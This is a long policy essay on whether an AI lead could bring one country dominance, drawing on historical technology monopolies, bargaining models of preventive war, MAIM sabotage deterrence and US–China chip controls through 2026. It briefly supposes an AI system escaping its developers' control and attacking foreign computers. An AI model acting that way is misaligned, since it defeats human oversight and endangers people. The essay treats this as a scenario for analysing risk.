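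Rising costs reduced the number of leading chipmakers, but rivals still repeatedly overtook the one in front. Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips in the 1980s, and Samsung later overtook the Japanese. TSMC began in 1987 with government money and technology from the Dutch company Philips. It started well behind Intel and passed it about 30 years later.

Lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on silicon, has gone further. The most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which air and glass absorb, so the light must travel through a vacuum and bounce off nearly perfect mirrors. ASML spent about two decades and more than €6 billion developing the machines. Its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon, which had once led the industry, gave up on EUV. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in ASML and helped pay for its research, because they needed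 at least one supplier to succeed.

The market is too small to support two suppliers easily. If ASML sells 200 machines, €6 billion of development adds €30 million to the cost of each. If two companies had each spent €6 billion and sold 100 machines, development would have added €60 million to the cost of each. A newcomer would also have to find suppliers for thousands of specialised parts, many of which only one company makes.

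This concentration gives governments leverage that Britain lacked in 1843. Anyone with a good workshop could then build a spinning machine from a few smuggled parts. An EUV machine is the size of a bus, needs regular service from its maker, and comes only from ASML, which knows where every one is. Stanhope's proposal to have machine makers report their customers would be easy to apply to EUV machines. American law also applies to ASML, a Dutch company, because it makes the light source for its machines in California. The United States and the Netherlands have used this leverage to keep EUV machines out of China.

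Such a monopoly gives its holder the power to refuse to sell, which is much weaker than the power to dominate. Neither ASML nor the Netherlands can make advanced chips alone. ASML needs German mirrors, American components and Asian customers, and the countries that supply it or buy from it could hurt it in turn. Refusing to sell also encourages the excluded country to build its own industry, as Belgium did with textile machinery, though ASML's machines are far harder to copy.

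### A country moved back in time

Dependence on suppliers is also the main objection to Kokotajlo's thought experiment, in which a great power travels back 30 years and fights the whole world of that time. His example was the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910. A commenter objected that Germany would lose the foreign trade it relied on, such as the supplies it received from the Soviet Union until 1941, which the Russia of 1910 could not have provided. Kokotajlo answered that Germany could conquer Western Europe before its economy collapsed and then use the captured industry. Failing that, he thought it could reorganise its economy within a year or two.

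The commenter replied that Germany could not have finished such a conquest because its reserves of fuel and ammunition were too small and the European industry of 1910 could not have replenished them. Earlier armies could feed themselves from the land and fight with captured weapons, but by the First World War guns and railways differed so much between countries that captured equipment was often useless. Kokotajlo conceded that the commenter might be right and called himself an "armchair general".

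Chips are a stronger example. If TSMC's newest factory arrived in 1996, nobody could service its EUV machines or supply its purest chemicals, and it would soon stop working. A real leader has suppliers, but only as long as they are willing to sell. The thought experiment pits one country against everyone else, including those suppliers. A country that tried to take over the world would therefore face the same shortage as the Germans in 1910, unless it had first built up its own stocks and factories or could seize those of others intact.

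Colonial history gives Kokotajlo better support. Small, technologically advanced countries defeated much larger ones, as when Britain defeated China. He also argued that any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not opposed it. In his view, no country dominated the world because none ever got 30 years ahead of the other leading countries. Germany and the United States were decades behind Britain in some industries around 1850 but never in all of them, which fits his explanation.

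### How much three cases can establish

Britain, the United States and ASML are famous because their leads were so large. A list of famous leads omits those that disappeared within a few years, so it cannot show how often a lead based on scale lasts. Even a random sample of three would be too small to estimate that. The leads also differ in kind, since Britain's was a share of manufacturing, the United States' was sole possession of a weapon, and ASML's was control of one tool.

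We also cannot know what would have happened under different conditions. Britain might have kept its lead longer with a modern customs service, or lost it sooner without its empire. The United States might have acted differently with 1,000 bombs in 1946 instead of nine. It showed restraint when its arsenal was small and a strong enemy army was close to its allies, which is weak evidence of how a government would act if it could disarm its rival at little risk.

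The largest difference is that none of these leads had research feedback. Spinning machines and atomic bombs did not help researchers design better ones. Computer chips do help engineers design the next chips, but people still do much of that work. Britain's failure to pull away permanently is therefore weak evidence about the case in which Sytsma's technology gap widens itself.

Faster technological progress would also leave governments less time to negotiate. The American nuclear monopoly lasted 49 months after the first test in July 1945, and diplomats at the United Nations spent six of those months discussing the Baruch Plan. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast and espionage kept pace, a monopoly of the same technical size would last about five months, less time than those discussions took.

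## Why a rival that expects to be outgrown may use force

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build an atomic bomb. A country that expects a rival's AI-driven economy to outgrow it has a similar reason to fight early, because its chance of winning will only get worse. Political scientists call a war fought for this reason a preventive war.

War is wasteful, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to divide whatever they are disputing instead of fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) gave two main reasons why they may fail to do so. One is that each government has private information about its own strength and will to fight that it cannot credibly reveal. The other is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it once it has grown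 stronger. This can cause war even when both governments know all the facts.

### How a sudden shift in power causes war

Suppose a leader and a follower dispute a prize worth 100 a year for ten years, such as the profits from a new industry. A war would cost each side 100, and the winner would take whatever remained of the prize. If the follower has a 40 percent chance of winning now, fighting is worth 300 to it (40 percent of 1,000, minus 100) and 500 to the leader. Peace would save the combined war costs of 200, so both would prefer a deal that gave the follower 350 and the leader 650.

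The leader will keep such a deal only while the follower can punish it for breaking it. Suppose the follower's chance of winning a war falls to 10 percent next year. It would then gain an average of 90 from war (10 percent of the remaining 900) but lose 100 fighting, so it would not fight, and the leader could keep the whole prize from then on. The follower can therefore count only on what it receives this year, at most 100, so it fights now, which is worth 300.

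If the follower's chance of winning falls only to 35 percent, war next year will still be worth 215 to it, and the leader will have to give it at least that much to prevent war. The follower can therefore get up to 315 from peace, 100 this year and 215 later. That is more than it expects from war this year, so a bargain is possible.

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed more generally that war follows if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the surplus is 200. When the follower's chance of winning falls to 10 percent, the value of war to the leader rises from 500 to 710 (90 percent of 900, minus 100). This shift of 210 is just large enough to cause a war.

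The follower in the example could have reason to attack even if it did not fear an invasion. Fearon stresses that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. In his example, the 1991 war over Kuwait, the United States did not want Iraq to control enough oil to dictate terms, though it did not expect an Iraqi invasion of its own territory. Similarly, a country that falls far behind in AI might keep its territory and still have to accept whatever the leader decides about trade, disputed borders or resources in space.

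### Why the speed of takeoff matters

The follower's chance can fall from 40 to 10 percent without causing a war if it falls slowly enough. The table shows what happens if it falls by six percentage points a year.

| Year | Follower's chance of winning | Value of war to the follower | Most it can get from peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 300 | 306 |
| 2 | 34% | 206 | 224 |
| 3 | 28% | 124 | 154 |
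| 4 | 22% | 54 | 100 |

From year 5, the follower would lose more from war than it could expect to win. It ends up as weak as in the first case, but in no year would it do better by fighting. But a drop from 40 to 30 percent within the first year would cause a war, because the follower could then get at most 270 from peace. A fast takeoff is therefore dangerous even if it shifts power only moderately, because the leader has too little time to compensate the follower before losing its own reason to do so.

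The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not credibly promise that, once stronger, it would leave Austria-Hungary alone. But the Germans also hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon is therefore more cautious than Taylor, and concludes that fear of decline made the Germans more willing to risk a war but did not cause the war by itself.

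Economic growth has seldom shifted power fast enough to create this problem. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) describe large and rapid economic shifts as exceedingly rare. Germany and the United States took decades to overtake Britain, which gave all three time to adjust. There is therefore little historical evidence of how governments would respond if one economy began to double every year.

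Countries can also go to war because avoiding war is expensive. In a second model by Powell, both countries can spend money on deterring each other. If they are patient and deterrence takes 20 percent of their combined output every year, at least one of them would gain from a war that permanently destroyed only 15 percent. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. An AI race without a clear end might put governments in the same position.

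### What the follower and the leader can do

A follower has several options besides war:

- It can buy access to the leader's AI, which raises its income but lets the leader cut it off later.
- It can imitate the leader, which works if it copies faster than the leader moves ahead.
- It can form a bloc with other followers and share research and hardware with them.
- It can place an embargo on goods the leader needs, as in the denial policies that Sytsma simulated.
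- It can sabotage the leader's AI projects.
- It can attack the data centres and chip factories, or the country itself.

Taiwan makes the last option a real possibility. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and that China and the United States already risk a conflict over its status. They expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

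The leader can share its technology, sell the use of it, restrict it, or use its lead to coerce others. Sharing and selling may slow the follower's decline. Restrictions speed it up, which can make a peaceful situation dangerous. If the follower's chance of winning a war would have fallen to 35 percent next year and export controls lower it to 30, a bargain is no longer possible. Coercion leaves the follower with less this year as well, so it has even less to lose by fighting.

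A company can provoke a foreign government without its own government's involvement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for preventing a bid for dominance is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They argue that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed, because it would threaten the others' survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. Each state would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to succeeding. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction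 (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of escalation for such a regime. A state could begin with cyberattacks or by secretly corrupting a rival's model, and in extreme cases could destroy data centres or chip supply chains. Precedents for sabotage include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied raids on Nazi Germany's. But the countries that carried them out did not face a nuclear power as strong as themselves.

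Sabotage could prevent a war in the earlier example. If the follower could spend 10 on cyberattacks that kept its chance of winning at 35 percent next year, it could get up to 305 from peace, slightly more than the 300 it expects from war. The threat alone might be enough, because a leader that expected sabotage would have less reason to rush. *Against racing to AGI* notes that such deterrence, unlike a race, would slow both sides down.

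But a state can deter a rival's progress only if it can detect it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this would be harder than the proposal assumes. Even METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, could not measure precisely how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign intelligence agency would have much less information.

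Mistakes would be common even if the agency was fairly good. Suppose that a rival makes a bid for dominance in one year out of 20, and that the agency detects 90 percent of these bids but also raises a false alarm in 10 percent of ordinary years. Over 200 years, it would detect nine of the ten bids and raise 19 false alarms. A state that attacked at every alarm would be wrong roughly two times out of three.

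It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. AI progress is gradual rather than a distinct event like a nuclear explosion, and the same data centre can train a medical model or one that designs weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* argues that the proposal's red lines are unclear and that states could not monitor them. It also argues that sabotage might not stop a rival's progress for long, which would make the threat less credible. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* adds that states may be unable to tell who sabotaged them or to retaliate.

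Finally, sabotage may escalate. If AI companies learned to protect their systems against spies and hackers, missile strikes would be the only credible threat left, and *Against racing to AGI* considers that situation dangerously unstable. The example assumed that sabotage would work at little loss to the rival, but a missile strike on a nuclear power's data centres could be as damaging to the rival as the war it was meant to prevent.

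Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, objected that threats of sabotage are unilateral and coercive. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. It admits that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expects norms to change. This reply answers the moral objection but does not help a government that cannot tell whether its rival is making such a bid.

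### Reasons to expect peace

Nuclear weapons make war much more damaging than in the example. If the follower lost 400 by fighting instead of 100, war would be worth nothing to it, and it would accept almost any peace. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also think politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

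Nuclear weapons would also protect a follower after the leader had outgrown it. A country with a hundredth of its rival's income can still deter an invasion if its missiles would survive a first strike, so its bargaining power need not collapse. Some writers fear that AI could find hidden submarines or make missile defences good enough to stop every missile. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon has since argued that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures.

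Belief in a first-strike advantage can be dangerous even if it is false. If each side thinks it has a 65 percent chance of winning if it strikes first and 35 percent if it waits, any division of the prize will leave at least one side expecting to gain by attacking, unless war would cost the two sides together at least 30 percent of the prize.

If a leader needs foreign chip equipment and a follower needs the leader's software, a war that disrupted their trade would hurt both. But Monteiro and Debs cite research suggesting that trade may support peace only when countries don't fear that their partners will cut them off. A leader that was using AI to replace its foreign suppliers would give those suppliers reason to fear being cut off.

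A growing world economy could make even a small share attractive. Suppose that AI raises the prize from 100 to 1,000 a year after the first year. If the follower gets the first 100 and then expects 10 percent of the prize through ordinary trade, peace is worth 1,000 to it. A war that destroyed the new technology would be worth only 300. But if the winner could keep the technology, war would be worth 3,540 to the follower (40 percent of 9,100, minus 100), which is more than peace. Growth therefore favours peace only if war would destroy the technology that produces it. Chip factories and data centres are fragile, which suggests that it would. But a government that fears for its survival may not accept higher income as compensation.

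Uncertainty about who will win the AI race can also delay a war. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a race need not carry a serious risk of war if each side believes it can win. Patell and Guest add that a follower may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the leader is on course to get one, or that the leader would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If the follower gives each of these claims a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, it puts the chance that all three are true at about 13 percent.

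In the example, this is low enough to make waiting worthwhile. Suppose the follower's chance of winning will either stay at 40 percent next year or fall to 10. If it stays at 40, war next year will be worth 260. The follower does better by waiting if it thinks the probability of a fall is below about 23 percent. But its estimate of that probability may rise quickly once AI begins to speed up.

Uncertainty can also lead to war, because both sides may overestimate their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance of winning, while Russian leaders were almost certain of victory. Fearon attributes part of this disagreement to Japan knowing its own army better than Russia did, and being unable to share what it knew without giving away its plans. AI capability is harder to measure than numbers of soldiers or missiles, so governments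 may disagree even more about who is ahead.

Experts disagree widely about the overall risk. Patell and Guest write that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider preventive conflict much more likely than Burdette and Demelash do in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All of them are reasoning from theory and analogy, since no country has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival to stop it from pulling ahead in AI.

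### Benefit sharing and verification

A rising state can reduce the danger by giving away some of its strength. European governments once expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals gain some too, and Fearon interprets this as a way to avoid preventive wars. An AI leader could give its rival chips or access to its data centres. In the example, the follower would accept peace if it received an extra 200 in the first year, or enough chips to keep its chance of winning at one third or more.

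The leader may fear that a concession will strengthen the follower, which will then ask for more. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected further demands, and the Soviet Union invaded. But Powell shows that concessions cause war only if a single concession shifts power a great deal. If war destroys 20 percent of the prize, one concession would have to raise the follower's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to cause war. The leader can deliver chips in small batches and stop if the follower breaks the agreement. Sharing a copy of the leader's best AI model is riskier because the follower gets all of it at once and cannot credibly give it back.

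A leader could also keep its technology and promise not to abuse it. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise credible. Spending money to show goodwill would not work, because a government that planned to dominate others would spend the same amount to avoid a war before it could do so. A public promise puts the country's reputation at stake, but a dominant country might care little about its reputation. Even a sincere government may change its mind or lose an election.

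They consider a deposit more promising. The leader would place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise. In the example, the leader gives the follower 100 this year and promises 200 later. Breaking the promise would save it 200, so a deposit of more than 200 would make keeping the promise cheaper. But dominance might be worth more than any deposit a government could afford. Whoever held the deposit would also have to be strong enough to keep it from a country with a decisive advantage.

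More ambitiously, the United States could build AI systems that refused to help threaten another country's survival. Other governments would have to verify that the known systems behaved this way and that there were no secret ones. Checking the known systems might reveal how they work, and ruling out secret ones might require tracking most of the country's large computers. AI systems also help build their successors, so the restriction would have to survive each new generation. Hardware that could enforce such limits may take several years to develop.

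Patell and Guest accept that no promise would fully reassure a follower that was certain of the leader's power and hostile intentions. A less certain follower needs less reassurance. In the example, if partial verification lowered its estimate of the danger from 30 percent to 20 percent, it would no longer have reason to attack. The promise would also only have to last until the follower caught up or found another way to protect itself.

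*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make itself resilient to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whoever leads the AI race. If both sides did this, each would have less to fear from falling behind, and neither would have to trust the other.

### A government and its own AI company

A government can face the same problem with a company inside its borders. Suppose an AI company earns profits of 100 a year for ten years and pays 30 percent in tax, or 300 in total. If the government seized the company, the best researchers would leave and profits would fall to 25 a year, or 250 in total, so the government does better by taxing it. But if the government expects the company to become powerful enough to avoid all tax after three years, it would collect only 90 in tax and would do better by seizing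 the company. Both sides would be better off if the company could make a binding commitment to keep paying.

Within a country, courts and tax authorities normally enforce such promises. The commitment problem appears only if the company might escape them by moving its operations abroad, using AI to influence elections and lawmakers, or becoming so important to national defence that the government did not dare to punish it. A government also has police and an army, so it can usually wait longer than a foreign rival could. It would act early because it feared losing control, and the company's size alone need not cause that fear.

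The company could reduce that fear by giving the government shares or letting inspectors work inside the company. These measures resemble the transfers between states that Fearon describes. They give the government some power now, while the company still has a reason to cooperate.

If they are not enough, the government can break the company up or take it over. A breakup prevents any one owner from becoming too powerful, but it gives up any returns to scale in research. A government that feared a foreign rival might therefore prefer a takeover, which keeps the research together.

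A takeover would give a few officials control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled superintelligence would gain so much power at home that democratic checks and balances would probably not survive. Legislators, courts and opposition parties would then have the same reason to distrust the government's promises as the government had to distrust the company's.

Those officials might also act to keep themselves in power at the country's expense. Powell models a ruling faction that fights a foreign war because winning would help it stay in office, and the same reasoning applies to seizing a company. Suppose whichever faction rules gets 80 percent of national income and the opposition gets the rest. If national income is 100 and each faction has an even chance of ruling next year, the current rulers can expect 50. If seizing the company lowered national income to 80 but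 raised their chance of staying in power to 90 percent, they could expect about 59.

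## How governments and AI companies have acted so far

A government has turned from economic competition to power politics if it gives up profitable sales to hold a rival back, takes over the direction of AI laboratories, threatens countries that supply its rival, or sorts countries into blocs with different access to the technology. Evidence against such a turn includes companies still selling to whoever pays, methods still spreading, and governments regulating foreign and domestic firms alike. There is evidence of both kinds from October 2022 to early December 2026.

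Whom a restriction covers is a better guide to its purpose than the government's stated motive, because a government can call almost any restriction a matter of national security. A rule meant to make AI safer should bind the country's own companies too, while one meant to preserve the country's lead in AI will usually exempt them. A government that wants money will allow a sale and tax it. Ordinary regulation applies to every firm that sells in the country, foreign or domestic.

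### American controls on chips

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, later explained that it wanted to limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". The table shows the main changes since then, most of them from *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, a Reuters explainer published by Business Standard.

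| Date | Change | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restrictions on advanced chips for China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Restrictions on chips designed to fall just below the limits, and on sales to Chinese companies abroad | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Wider controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | A worldwide licence requirement, the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter on paper |
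| May 2025 | A decision not to enforce the worldwide requirement | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies in other countries | Tighter |

If rivalry alone had driven this policy, the controls should have tightened steadily. Instead, the Trump administration loosened them twice before tightening them again.

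In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, one of its more powerful chips but not its best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the conditions in January. An exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity needed to fill them. It may ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it has shipped for use in the United States, so at least two thirds of the two countries' H200s stay in the United States.

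The bureau wrote that it wanted to preserve American "technological superiority" and keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Kokotajlo expected a leading AI company to act similarly, selling its second-best system and keeping the best for itself. Trump suggested in November 2026 that Nvidia might sell its newer Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

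The government also wanted money. It would have had no reason to allow the chip sales if it cared only about holding China back. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that a proclamation issued alongside the rule put a 25 percent tariff on such chips when a company imports them for customers outside the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the licence conditions require an American laboratory to test chips before they go to China, so the chips have to pass through the United States, where the tariff applies.

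Nvidia asked two Chinese buyers, Alibaba and ByteDance, to comment on the proposed conditions of sale and passed their comments to American officials, according to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). It is unclear whether the officials changed anything as a result. Consulting a rival country's companies on the conditions of a sale is much closer to commercial bargaining than to an embargo.

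Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, but far fewer reached China. Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In the quarter ending on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the series that includes the H200, according to *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю* (on the Ukrainian site izvestia.kiev.ua, citing Reuters). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

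Nvidia then stopped these shipments altogether without explaining why, although it still had American permission. Its chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was causing major changes in the company's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Political pressure may have led Nvidia to stop sales that the licensing rules allowed.

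### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies could use advanced American chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, which could buy the chips without a licence. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that rented capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

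A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this trade. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of how much computing a set of chips can do. The January rule covers chips of up to 21,000 units, so about 570 of the fastest would reach the threshold. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

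If the rule worked perfectly, China could lose about a quarter of its AI computing power. It could replace the loss in roughly three months if its supply of chips otherwise grew as fast as the world's has, about 3.3-fold a year. In practice it would take longer, because the controls also slow that growth.

Enforcement is unlikely to be perfect, though. Khaleej Times, citing Reuters, reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October even though it was on an American blacklist. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which American companies may not export to China.

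The November rule fits the description of power politics better than any earlier rule because it puts pressure on third countries. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips. The Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Foreign companies that help with evasion may be added to the trade blacklist.

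The rule also treats some American partners differently from others. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the United Arab Emirates needs licences except for deals among preapproved companies, and that chip designers based in Israel cannot get the easier treatment available to those in Taiwan and many allied countries. These distinctions are less systematic than those in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the November rule formally cancelled. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the older rule would have let companies from the United States and some allied countries build data centres almost anywhere under a single authorisation, while companies from elsewhere would have needed permission for specific locations.

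Rivalry with China was clearly a motive for the rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the congressional committee on China, said it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). But the rule also gives companies with headquarters in the United States an advantage over local competitors in the five countries, because they can still send chips to their own data centres there without a licence if the supplier reports the shipment. The rule also exempts systems that only recommend products or videos, so Chinese retailers and social media companies can keep renting chips for these.

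Domestic politics affected the timing. In early November, Nvidia's board began investigating its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over his relationship with a businesswoman whom American security services reportedly suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China called the accusation groundless. The affair drew attention to the gap in the controls and to the Singaporean data-centre company she had led, which American authorities were already investigating for possible smuggling.

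The administration was also divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and ordered its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of a split between agencies. It also questions the rule's legal basis. The bureau had previously advised that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. If a court agrees that the bureau needs a new law, companies could resume the rentals. The growth and war models described earlier treat each country as a single actor with one aim, which does not describe this government well.

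### China's responses

In December 2024, China retaliated against American chip restrictions by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Manufacturers use these materials in chips, satellites and weapons, and China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, which gives it leverage similar to ASML's. Chinese export controls helped make the United States back down in the trade war of 2025.

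The two countries then agreed a truce, and China suspended the minerals ban in November 2025. A year later, its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with the rule on rented chips (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). But on 24 November it extended the suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027, while a separate ban on sales to American military users stayed in force (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

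The United States and China can each hurt the other, which has limited their conflict so far, but both are trying to become less dependent on each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple", and China has been restricting its own companies' purchases of American chips.

In August 2026, China allowed ByteDance and Tencent to import their first H200 chips, approving imports case by case. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, most of each company's US allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. Meanwhile, Chinese chipmakers took over the domestic market.

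Sytsma's model does not include a follower that turns down hardware it could buy. Turning down hardware leaves the follower with less computing power now, but it creates customers for domestic chipmakers, who improve with practice, as Belgian machine makers did when Britain banned machinery exports. It also makes the follower less vulnerable if the leader stops selling. Nvidia halted shipments in November, within months of the first deliveries, which suggests that China was right to worry about losing its supply. China's restriction is also ordinary protection for a domestic industry, so it does not show that China has given up on commercial competition.

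### Access to the strongest models

The United States has moved away from restricting exports of AI models. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of the weights of certain advanced models, but the November rule removed this control. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. If governments thought AI models themselves would decide the balance of power, we would expect them to restrict models as well as chips.

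This is weak evidence against the last claim in the chain. The leading companies already keep the weights of their best models secret, so a legal ban might have added little. The rule also restricts intermediaries that train or supply models for Chinese companies using large amounts of computing power. American officials may have concluded that chips are easier to control because they cannot be copied.

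Companies have restricted some models themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI decided to give only a small group of testers full access to the hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests from Americans as well as foreigners, which suggests that safety was the main motive. Even so, such a restriction can create a privileged group, because the testers can find software weaknesses that others cannot.

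Models that anyone can download are harder to restrict. Chinese developers publish many of them, and according to Singh, a source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers feared an American ban. A ban would keep American customers from using Chinese models but could not recall copies already in use elsewhere. As long as open models stay about four months behind the best closed ones, a company that withholds a model gets a few months of exclusive use.

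### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to hold regular talks about AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said the talks would resume by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about incidents. They published almost identical descriptions, which ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text refers to AI.

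Bessent set out US aims for the talks in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two governments to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and to avoid misunderstandings, but warned that they should have no illusions about their differences. His department's chip rule became public six days later.

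Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They greeted each other warmly and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed to keep people involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

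The promise requires little of either country at present and would be very hard to check from outside. The warning channel may matter more. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and attacked computers in the other country, the developers' government could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered the attack. This would reduce the risk of war through misunderstanding, but it would not address the commitment problem.

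*AI 2040* proposes that the two countries go much further in being open about their AI research, which could make deterrence safer. In the earlier example of an intelligence agency watching for bids for dominance, about two thirds of the alarms were false. If openness cut the agency's false alarms from 10 percent of ordinary years to 2 percent, less than a third of its alarms would be false.

Openness would also let the follower copy the leader's methods, and American export controls try to slow such copying. The leader has to decide whether a smaller risk of conflict is worth a shorter lead. The two governments plan to exchange testing methods and incident reports, which reveal much less about how to build better AI. Sharing them therefore poses little risk to the leader's advantage, but it also gives the follower little reassurance that the leader is not seeking dominance.

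### Governments and their own AI companies

Governments have not tried to direct research at the leading American laboratories as the Manhattan Project directed physicists. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on AI, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The government would presumably have asked for more if it feared losing control of these companies.

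The next day, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios described it as an AI safety investigation. Because it covers the whole industry, it looks like ordinary regulation rather than an attempt to break up a dominant firm. An investigation can give a government leverage over the companies, whatever its original purpose.

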